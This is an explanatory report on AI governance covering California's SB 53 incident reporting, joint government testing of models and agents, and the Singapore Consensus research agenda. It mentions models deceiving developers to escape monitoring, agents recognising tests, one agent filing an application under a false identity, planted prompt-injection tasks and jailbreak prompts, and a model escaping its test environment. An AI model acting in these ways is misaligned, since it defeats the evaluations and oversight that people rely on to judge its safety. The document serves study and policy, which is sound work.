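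California has made some of this reporting compulsory. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

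The Brad Pitt fraud would fall far below California's threshold, though it easily fits the OECD's definition. If a model deceived its developer inside the company, the developer might have to report it to the state, but the case would reach the OECD's monitor only if someone told the press. SB 53 therefore covers the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk, which voluntary reporting is least likely to reveal. Its weakness is that other governments have learned little from the reports so far, because they are exempt from public records requests and the state need not publish an anonymised summary until 2027.

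Voluntary reporting can work when the people reporting have something to gain. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A company that admits a failure in its Hiroshima report gets no such protection, and its competitors can read the admission. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers roles for both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. For AI, it would be sensible to require reports of the most serious events and offer confidentiality for near misses.

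The OECD's definitions have influenced law more than its collections have, mainly through its older definition of AI. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and SB 53 all define AI in words close to the OECD's, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. For serious incidents, Perset and Aranda instead aligned their definition with the draft AI Act. California wrote its own list of incidents. The strongest sign of interest in the OECD's reporting format is the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents from September 2025, which aimed to align with it. The EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

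## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI models. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Between November 2024 and July 2025 it published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes ran an agreed test on the same AI models and compared their methods. These institutes can take measurements themselves, whereas the OECD's collections depend on what journalists and companies choose to report.

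### From "safety" to "measurement"

The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was originally called, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The launch included more than $11 million in funding for research on AI-generated content, according to the US Department of Commerce.

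Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks earlier, and the American institute's future was in doubt. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, also noted that Britain seemed to be moving away from forcing developers to hand over their models for testing. Both institutes survived but dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

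The Network took its new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents testing mainly as a way to build the public trust needed for people to adopt AI. The UK also became the Network's coordinator, responsible for organising the drafting of shared guidance.

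American officials were more direct about why they take part. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI participates to support practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but founding members of scientific bodies rarely say so openly.

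China is not a member of the Network, and the American statement makes an invitation seem unlikely. Chinese and Western researchers have collaborated elsewhere, for example on the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety. But the Network's common methods don't extend to the Chinese institutions that test Chinese models.

Most members have no power over AI companies. The exception is the EU, which is represented by the European Commission's AI Office. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

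### One model in three laboratories

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a pilot exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). Leading models already scored so highly on two of these that the institutes could learn little about AI from the results, but they accepted this because they were rehearsing a procedure.

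One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Even so, their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce.

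Either setting can make the software mark a correct solution wrong. If the answer is 72 and the model reaches its length limit one line before writing it, the software finds no answer and marks the problem wrong. It may do the same if the model writes "72 clips in total" and the software is set to accept only a number. Once the teams had aligned their settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The benchmark's full test set has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used all of them, about 83 answers changed from wrong to right.

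The institutes' results on SQuAD2.0 also differed, although none of them had made a mistake. This benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model invents an answer. Britain gave the model basic instructions without examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The United States had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7.

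The two scores are fair measures of slightly different things. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the model's best performance. A law covering every model that scored above 80 would have applied to this one based on the American test but not the British test.

Only the Americans ran the model on the remaining benchmark, which covers 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written their examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, and members suggested that examples in each language might give a fairer result.

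### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, focused mainly on languages. The institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Korean. Singapore led this part with Japan. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

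The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, using people and software, and had native speakers check the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore tested two downloadable models with them, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which appear in the results only as Model A and Model B. Another language model labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then labelled the responses too, and the human label counted where the two differed.

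On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10–15%. Scores varied more between types of harm than between languages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and those protecting intellectual property were generally the strongest.

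| Language | Safeguard results | Responses on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Reasonably good on privacy and intellectual property, the only areas tested | 5% or less |
| English | Slightly ahead overall, but about 8% (Model A) and 14% (Model B) below the best language on privacy | 5% or less |
| Farsi | Refusals came with poorer explanations than in English; more invented or meaningless text | 8.9% |
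| French | Models tended to avoid blunt refusals | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Only about half of responses to jailbreaking acceptable for at least one model | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | As for Japanese on jailbreaking; the two models up to 31 points apart | 5% or less |
| Korean | As for Japanese on jailbreaking | 6.7% |
| Malay | Warnings sometimes came with partly harmful advice | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Slightly behind English; warnings sometimes came with partly harmful advice | 10.6% |
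| Telugu | As for Mandarin, with more invented or meaningless text | 15.0% |

The judge most often went wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model replied that this was technically possible, listed some conditions and recommended asking a lawyer or a testing service. The judge accepted the response as factual and noted the warning. The human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea. A reasonable person could agree with the judge, and annotators sometimes changed their own minds when they saw the same prompt again.

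These disagreements are large enough to alter the findings. If every Japanese disagreement went the same way as the DNA case, the judge would have rated the share of acceptable responses almost 19 percentage points higher than the humans did, which is more than the gap between English and the other languages. An institute that relied on the judge might wrongly conclude that Japanese safeguards were as good as English ones because of these scoring errors.

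Translation raises a similar problem, because what counts as harmful depends on where the user lives. Canada's institute translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but assessed the answers as if the user were a Hong Kong immigrant in Canada. Some of the requests, though intended to be malicious, were not malicious under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. This would make each test more realistic, but scores would be harder to compare because the versions would differ in content as well as language.

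The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, though mainly to check whether the computing set-up affected the results.

Britain led a smaller strand on cybersecurity, which tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking challenges in English and Korean and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, running each one ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for these tests, but reports that agreeing on prompts and software at the start saved the time that the pilot's teams had spent reconciling their results.

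### Agents and lenient judges

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they can do harm at any step, even if their final message is harmless. In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on agents, in which the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity.

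Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. It gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were ordinary errands in which the agent came across a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, and had to ignore it. Still others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. A careful agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user what to do.

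Model A, the larger of the two, passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B's mean was about 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English than in other languages, but only Model A did better in English. Both means are far below the rates for chatbots in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

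The pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a benign task or, in some of these tasks, could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks. A more capable model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also complete more of the malicious tasks that it failed to refuse.

Translation also caused some failures, because the testers had to translate parts of the tools as well as the tasks. For example, if a task asks the agent to send Mary her invoice, the translator might give Mary a Korean name in the task but leave "Mary" in the simulated address book. The agent then can't find the recipient, and the Korean score falls. Seah and colleagues reported mismatches of this kind. With only 156 tasks, three of them can change a pass rate by about two points.

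Two other language models judged the agents' behaviour and did worse than the judge in the multilingual exercise. The better one disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. Both models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

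The judges made several kinds of error:

- They misread the task. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified this as benign.
- They excused partial compliance. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed them for starting, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished.
- They contradicted themselves. One judge recognised that an agent had begun to carry out a task and still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

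In most languages, these errors made the judges more lenient than the human annotators, so a laboratory that relied on the judges would overestimate how safe its agents were. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent filed an official application under a false identity it had invented, then advised using such simulations responsibly. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so even a perfect judge could not determine from the test how safe the agent is.

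The UK led the cybersecurity strand, and Australia and the EU AI Office also ran models. They tested two agents on the 40 challenges in the Cybench benchmark and the 79 in Intercode, an easier one, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no clear difference. Chance also affected the results. For about half the Intercode challenges, each agent succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others, so a test that allows one attempt can miss something the agent can do.

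One agent also did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their full account, while the UK institute identifies it as Model F in its summary. The full account is more likely to be right, since it gives the results by temperature and a possible reason for the difference.

Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not be true of stronger models, and later British work cited in the Network's 2026 guidance found that higher token limits did raise success rates on cyber tasks. Up to 40% of the tasks an agent failed involved faults in the test environment, which may have made the agents look weaker than they were.

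### Who runs the models

All the members worked on the exercises, but they did different work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise, for a total of 29 records.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
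| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No recorded role | Led and ran models | Translated and labelled |
| Australia | No recorded role | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | No recorded role | Supplied a benchmark, labelled | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | No recorded role | Translated and labelled | Ran models |
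| EU AI Office | No recorded role | Helped with analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No recorded role | Translated and labelled | Translated and labelled |
| Kenya | No recorded role | Labelled | Wrote tasks, translated and labelled |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, labelled and analysed responses in Kiswahili in the multilingual exercise. It did considerably more in the agent exercise, where its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, built the tools for them, translated and annotated, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Three other institutes that weren't leading also contributed substantially to the design, and all three ran models.

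Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what a test measures from control over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects. Where African researchers designed a test but depended on others to run it, for example with free credits from OpenAI, the projects were at most partly independent. In the two most independent projects, Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda and a South African study of sentiment in tweets, the researchers controlled both the design and the resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

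The members may simply have divided the work efficiently. Canada, a rich country, also had no recorded role in running models, and the documents do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted one. Some roles may also have gone unreported. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are free to download, so Kenya did not need Singapore's permission to use them, though it would have needed the hardware and staff. Other members also rely on outside help. Australia drew on researchers from the national science agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

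The judges in the agent exercise performed worst in languages such as Kiswahili, but the Kenyans best able to spot the errors had little say over how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. That would probably slow the exercises and could bring back the differences in method that the institutes had removed by sharing software. Letting Kenya test and adjust the Kiswahili judge would be an easier first step.

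### Eight principles and a guide

After San Diego the Network turned from testing to writing guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. In short, evaluators should:

1. decide what a test is for before they design or run it
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
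3. choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
4. check results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
5. describe each test separately when they report several
6. write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them
7. state how uncertain the results are, and test under realistic conditions
8. consider other languages and cultures

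Few researchers would object to any of these, and several match lessons from the exercises. The differing SQuAD2.0 scores, for example, show why a test's purpose has to determine its settings. The members left the harder questions open, including whether a test needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also did not settle what to test when money is short, how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it.

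Individual institutes have since proposed answers to some of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these answers. France's institute advises testers with limited resources to ask which decision a result will inform, and to begin with quick tests. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as data sets on chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's institute recommends testing products in realistic settings with both human and automated scoring. These papers express the views of individual institutes, and the Network has not adopted them.

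*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments, is the main product so far of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members completed it at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is much more specific than the eight principles. For instance, it tells evaluators to divide a benchmark into separate parts so that they don't report a score on questions they have already used to improve their prompts. They might use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remainder only for the final score.

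Evaluators who use a language model as a judge should compare its labels with human labels on a representative sample. They should also keep full records of the model version, the settings and the judge's decisions. With these records, the pilot's teams could have found the cause of Singapore's low score more quickly.

The guide covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written, and it doesn't explain how to interpret the results. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents, the main subjects of the multilingual and agent exercises. The guide does say that many of its practices also suit agents, and the members plan to work on agents next.

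### Effects on practice

The clearest changes are in the exercises themselves. After the pilot, the institutes agreed on their cybersecurity prompts in advance. After the multilingual exercise, they used two judges instead of one and moved the judges' labels to a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators.

There is less evidence that institutes have changed what they do on their own. The American and British institutes have written a joint paper on how to analyse test records, and the guide cites it. But the two were already working closely in 2024, when they jointly tested a model from Anthropic, so they might have written the paper without the Network.

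Much of the guide comes from work the Network's larger members had already done. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, American draft guidance on automated tests, and refers readers to British and Singaporean documents for further detail. NIST had already said that the agreement reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The Network may therefore have spread American, British and Singaporean methods more than it has changed them. This is still useful to a country setting up an institute without methods of its own.

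The effect on formal standards is harder to find. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but the EU published that code in July 2025, before the Network had agreed on its principles. Australia's government put a summary of the guide on its website within weeks (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026), but this does not oblige anyone to use the guide. A law that cites the guide would be stronger evidence, as would an institute saying that it changed its own tests because of an exercise. The Network's announcements up to July 2026 mention neither.

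The change of name may have helped to keep the United States involved. The American institute skipped the agent exercise in mid-2025, then hosted the December meeting at which the Network dropped "safety" from its name. No member has said that the new name and American participation were connected, but the name suits the US administration, which had already removed the word from the name of its own institute. If the United States left, the Network would lose the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

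The new name is also more accurate in one respect, because the old one implied more than the institutes were delivering. The reports on all three exercises stress that the aim was to improve methods, and none of them declares a model safe or unsafe.

The drawback is that the Network's purpose has narrowed. At its launch it issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, but in 2026 its members could not agree on whether a test needs a theory of harm. They have also stopped publishing joint tests. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for a later exercise and found none. The change of name may not be the reason, since writing guidance takes staff away from testing. But shared principles alone would not have revealed the fault in Singapore's mathematics score, which was found only because three institutes had tested the same model.

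## The Singapore Consensus and what rival states can research together

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities in AI safety. More than 100 experts from 11 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on it in April 2025, and a second meeting revised it in 2026. Because these meetings include Chinese experts, they raise the problem that research with a rival might make the rival stronger. The International Network can mostly avoid this problem because its joint tests leave Chinese experts out.

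### How the experts wrote the 2025 list

Singapore's government hosted the meeting on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight academics wrote the first draft. Six of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked in North America or Singapore, and the other two, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST, the UK institute and others. All the participants received the draft, and the organisers revised it several times in response to their comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contains what the organisers considered "points of broad consensus", but readers can't tell how many participants disputed a given item.

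The participants included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and from government institutes in Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the Chinese contributors came from universities and research bodies such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The list of contributors includes no US federal agency, but it does include an official from New York City. Everyone took part in an individual capacity, so the meeting would usually be classed as Track 1.5. The organisers did not explain how they chose the participants.

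The priorities fall into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe an AI system's harms are. One aim is to build secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model without seeing its parameters, and its developer can't see which tests they run.
- Development covers ways to build trustworthy systems: specifying how a system should behave, designing it to behave that way, and verifying that it does. Each step has unsolved problems. For example, a few dozen steps of further training are often enough to strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
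- Control covers monitoring and intervention after release, including off-switches, ways to trace where a model or its output came from, and plans for responding to accidents.

The line between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to development if it is part of the system, and to control if an operator adds it from outside.

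Together the areas cover most of technical AI safety, and the contributors did not rank them. This must have made agreement easier, since few researchers had to accept that their own field mattered less than another. The contributors left out policy research. They acknowledged that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of advanced AI, while others consider it likely. They treated this disagreement as a reason to study the question, so people with opposite views of the danger could support the same research.

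### What changed in 2026

The second meeting took place on 18–19 May 2026, and the organisers published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in July.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Committee in charge | 8 members, 2 from Chinese organisations | 14 members, 5 from Chinese organisations |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
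| Science of measurement | Has its own section | No separate section |
| AI agents | Discussed in the main text | Also the subject of a companion report |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Large US developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | The same except xAI |

Societal resilience means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that aren't prevented. In 2025 it was the last topic in the research area called control. The contributors made it a separate area because misuse had grown and downloadable models were only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. The new area therefore includes faster repair of software vulnerabilities and shared reporting of incidents.

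The contributors also put more emphasis on models recognising when they are being tested, which some agents in the Network's joint exercise had done. They cite Apollo Research, an outside testing group, which found that a Claude 4.6 model so often said it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

The 2025 section on metrology, the science of measurement, criticised AI tests for lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. Some of this concern survives in the 2026 section on evaluations, which asks testers to record details such as the system's version and how they prompted it. It's a little odd that the subject lost its own section a few months after the International Network put "measurement" in its name. Perhaps the contributors thought the institutes were now dealing with it.

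The companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For each principle, the report describes relevant rules in places including China, the EU, Singapore and the United States, along with technical practices from industry. This work is closer to drafting a standard than to setting a research agenda.

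Chinese participation became broader and more practical. The Chinese companies that joined train or deploy large models. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry that also runs safety tests on models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, supplied one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat. The contributor list in the 2026 edition includes American companies and academics, but again no US federal body.

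### Effects on research spending

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, Singaporean officials involved in the project presented it as a shared roadmap for research. In 2026 the contributors said they hoped to "inform research funding". But in their summary and introduction, where one would expect them to report any success, they don't name a funder or institute that changed its spending because of the 2025 list. They do say that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work.

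Even if a funder started paying for research on a listed topic, that would be weak evidence of influence, because the committee compiled the list partly from the agendas of organisations that already paid for such research. One topic is AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA, a British government research funder, published its plans for a programme on this in 2024 and was funding the work before the Consensus. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, attended the 2025 meeting. A call for proposals that cited the Consensus as its reason for adding a topic would be much better evidence.

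More research may not be the greatest need, either. The contributors wrote in 2026 that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They said developers needed stronger incentives to use them, and a list of research priorities can't provide those incentives.

### Four risks of working with a rival

The Consensus relies on the idea that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest" and that competitors gain from sharing it. Boeing and Airbus, for example, exchange information on aviation safety because a crash damages confidence in all aircraft. The objection is that safety research can also make AI more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to say harmful things but also more useful for almost any purpose,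 including military ones.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this objection. The Consensus cites the paper to support the idea of mutual interest, but the paper is not an independent check on the Consensus. Bengio is a co-author, as is Sören Mindermann, who helped write both editions.

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it stayed ahead for the rest of the period studied. Still, a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures don't show what happened after ChatGPT made AI a much bigger political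 issue.

Governments have also shared safety technology with enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Researchers who work with a rival country usually have to check their partners against sanctions lists and consult export controls. Few of these checks consider what is particular to AI. Bucknall and colleagues therefore propose asking whether a project could:

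1. advance the most dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
2. improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own
3. expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid
4. give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They rated four kinds of technical work against these risks:

| | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
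|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. The two sides can agree beforehand what an inspector may learn. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty allowed surveillance flights only with certified sensors of a set resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might notice its security arrangements, and a country that helped design the checking software might leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws.

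Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks for developers or a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly write down what both sides already know. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. But a partner could also use it for other purposes, such as training a more dangerous model on a computing cluster built for safety experiments.

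Evaluations are riskier for rival states to research together than one might expect. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out the most it can do, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own model. For instance, asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Tests for weapons-related abilities also need expert knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk.

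These ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues and include no measurements. They cover only the risks of each kind of cooperation, because the researchers did not try to estimate the benefits. No category scored worse than moderate, and the researchers say explicitly that the riskier categories are not off limits.

### Common ground in American and Chinese documents

A safe project can still fail to make progress if one government has no interest in it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that both countries already cared about. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its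 own public.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or policy it discussed. They labelled 241 Chinese and 189 American passages. Two of the researchers then independently graded how much the countries agreed on each subject, and settled any differences between their grades by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
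|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

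Agreement is strongest on low-stakes points, such as wanting reliable AI and consulting experts, which hardly any government would openly oppose. On dangerous capabilities, the documents use similar words for different concerns. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a chemical or biological weapon. CAICT's tests also covered hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. A model could pass a test for forbidden text and still substantially help a chemist with bad intentions, so a shared score would mean little until the two sides agreed on what to measure.

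The American half of the comparison is out of date. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many from Biden's now-revoked order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that American policy on standards and chip exports has changed less than the rhetoric. The Chinese half may be out of date too. CAICT staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus, which gives priority to measuring how much a model increases an attacker's abilities, and this is close to the question in Biden's order.

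### Proliferation and capability disclosure

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two kinds of leak that can occur in Track II talks. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Unintended capability disclosure is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how strong its country's systems are. An engineer who explains a training method to a rival causes proliferation. If she mentions only that her company's new model can find flaws in banking software, she discloses a capability without explaining how to reproduce it.

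Sharing some information can let others infer more. If a developer reveals that it has begun testing whether its models can help with bioweapons, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are getting close to providing such help. A rival that learned a country was strong in cyber defence could invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete elsewhere.

It's less clear whether disclosure would make countries race harder to build powerful AI. Guest and Williams compare two formal models of such a race. In one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the other, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments sometimes reveal their strength deliberately to reassure or deter others, which doesn't count as unintended disclosure.

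Guest and Williams recommend that Track II talks cover subjects experts can discuss using published information, such as lessons from regulation or ways to stop dangerous AI spreading to other countries. They also favour technical research that does little to make a single model more capable, such as work on keeping AI systems safe when they interact. They advise participants not to describe what they have seen in unreleased models, though they admit that doing so would often make the talks more productive.

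### Two projects

Incident reporting is a good candidate for cooperation. In September 2026 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, named it as possible common ground between countries, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). In October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot, AsiaOne reported in *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). If China and the United States joined, they could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain.

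This passes all four of Bucknall and colleagues' tests, because nobody has to improve a model, teach a technique, describe a power grid or give a rival access to a computer. The IAPS distinction reveals a problem that arises once countries start filling in the form. A report that an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment would disclose a capability, even if it left out how the model did it. Bucknall and colleagues' table has no column for this, because its column on secrets concerns technology other than AI. The pilot could limit the harm by making the model's name and version optional, as the OECD's form does, or by delaying publication.

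Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of documents found only weak overlap on disclosing information about AI systems, which suggests that incident reporting could be hard to agree on even if it is safe. They did not look for policies on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues also favour, so the comparison can't show whether either government wants it.

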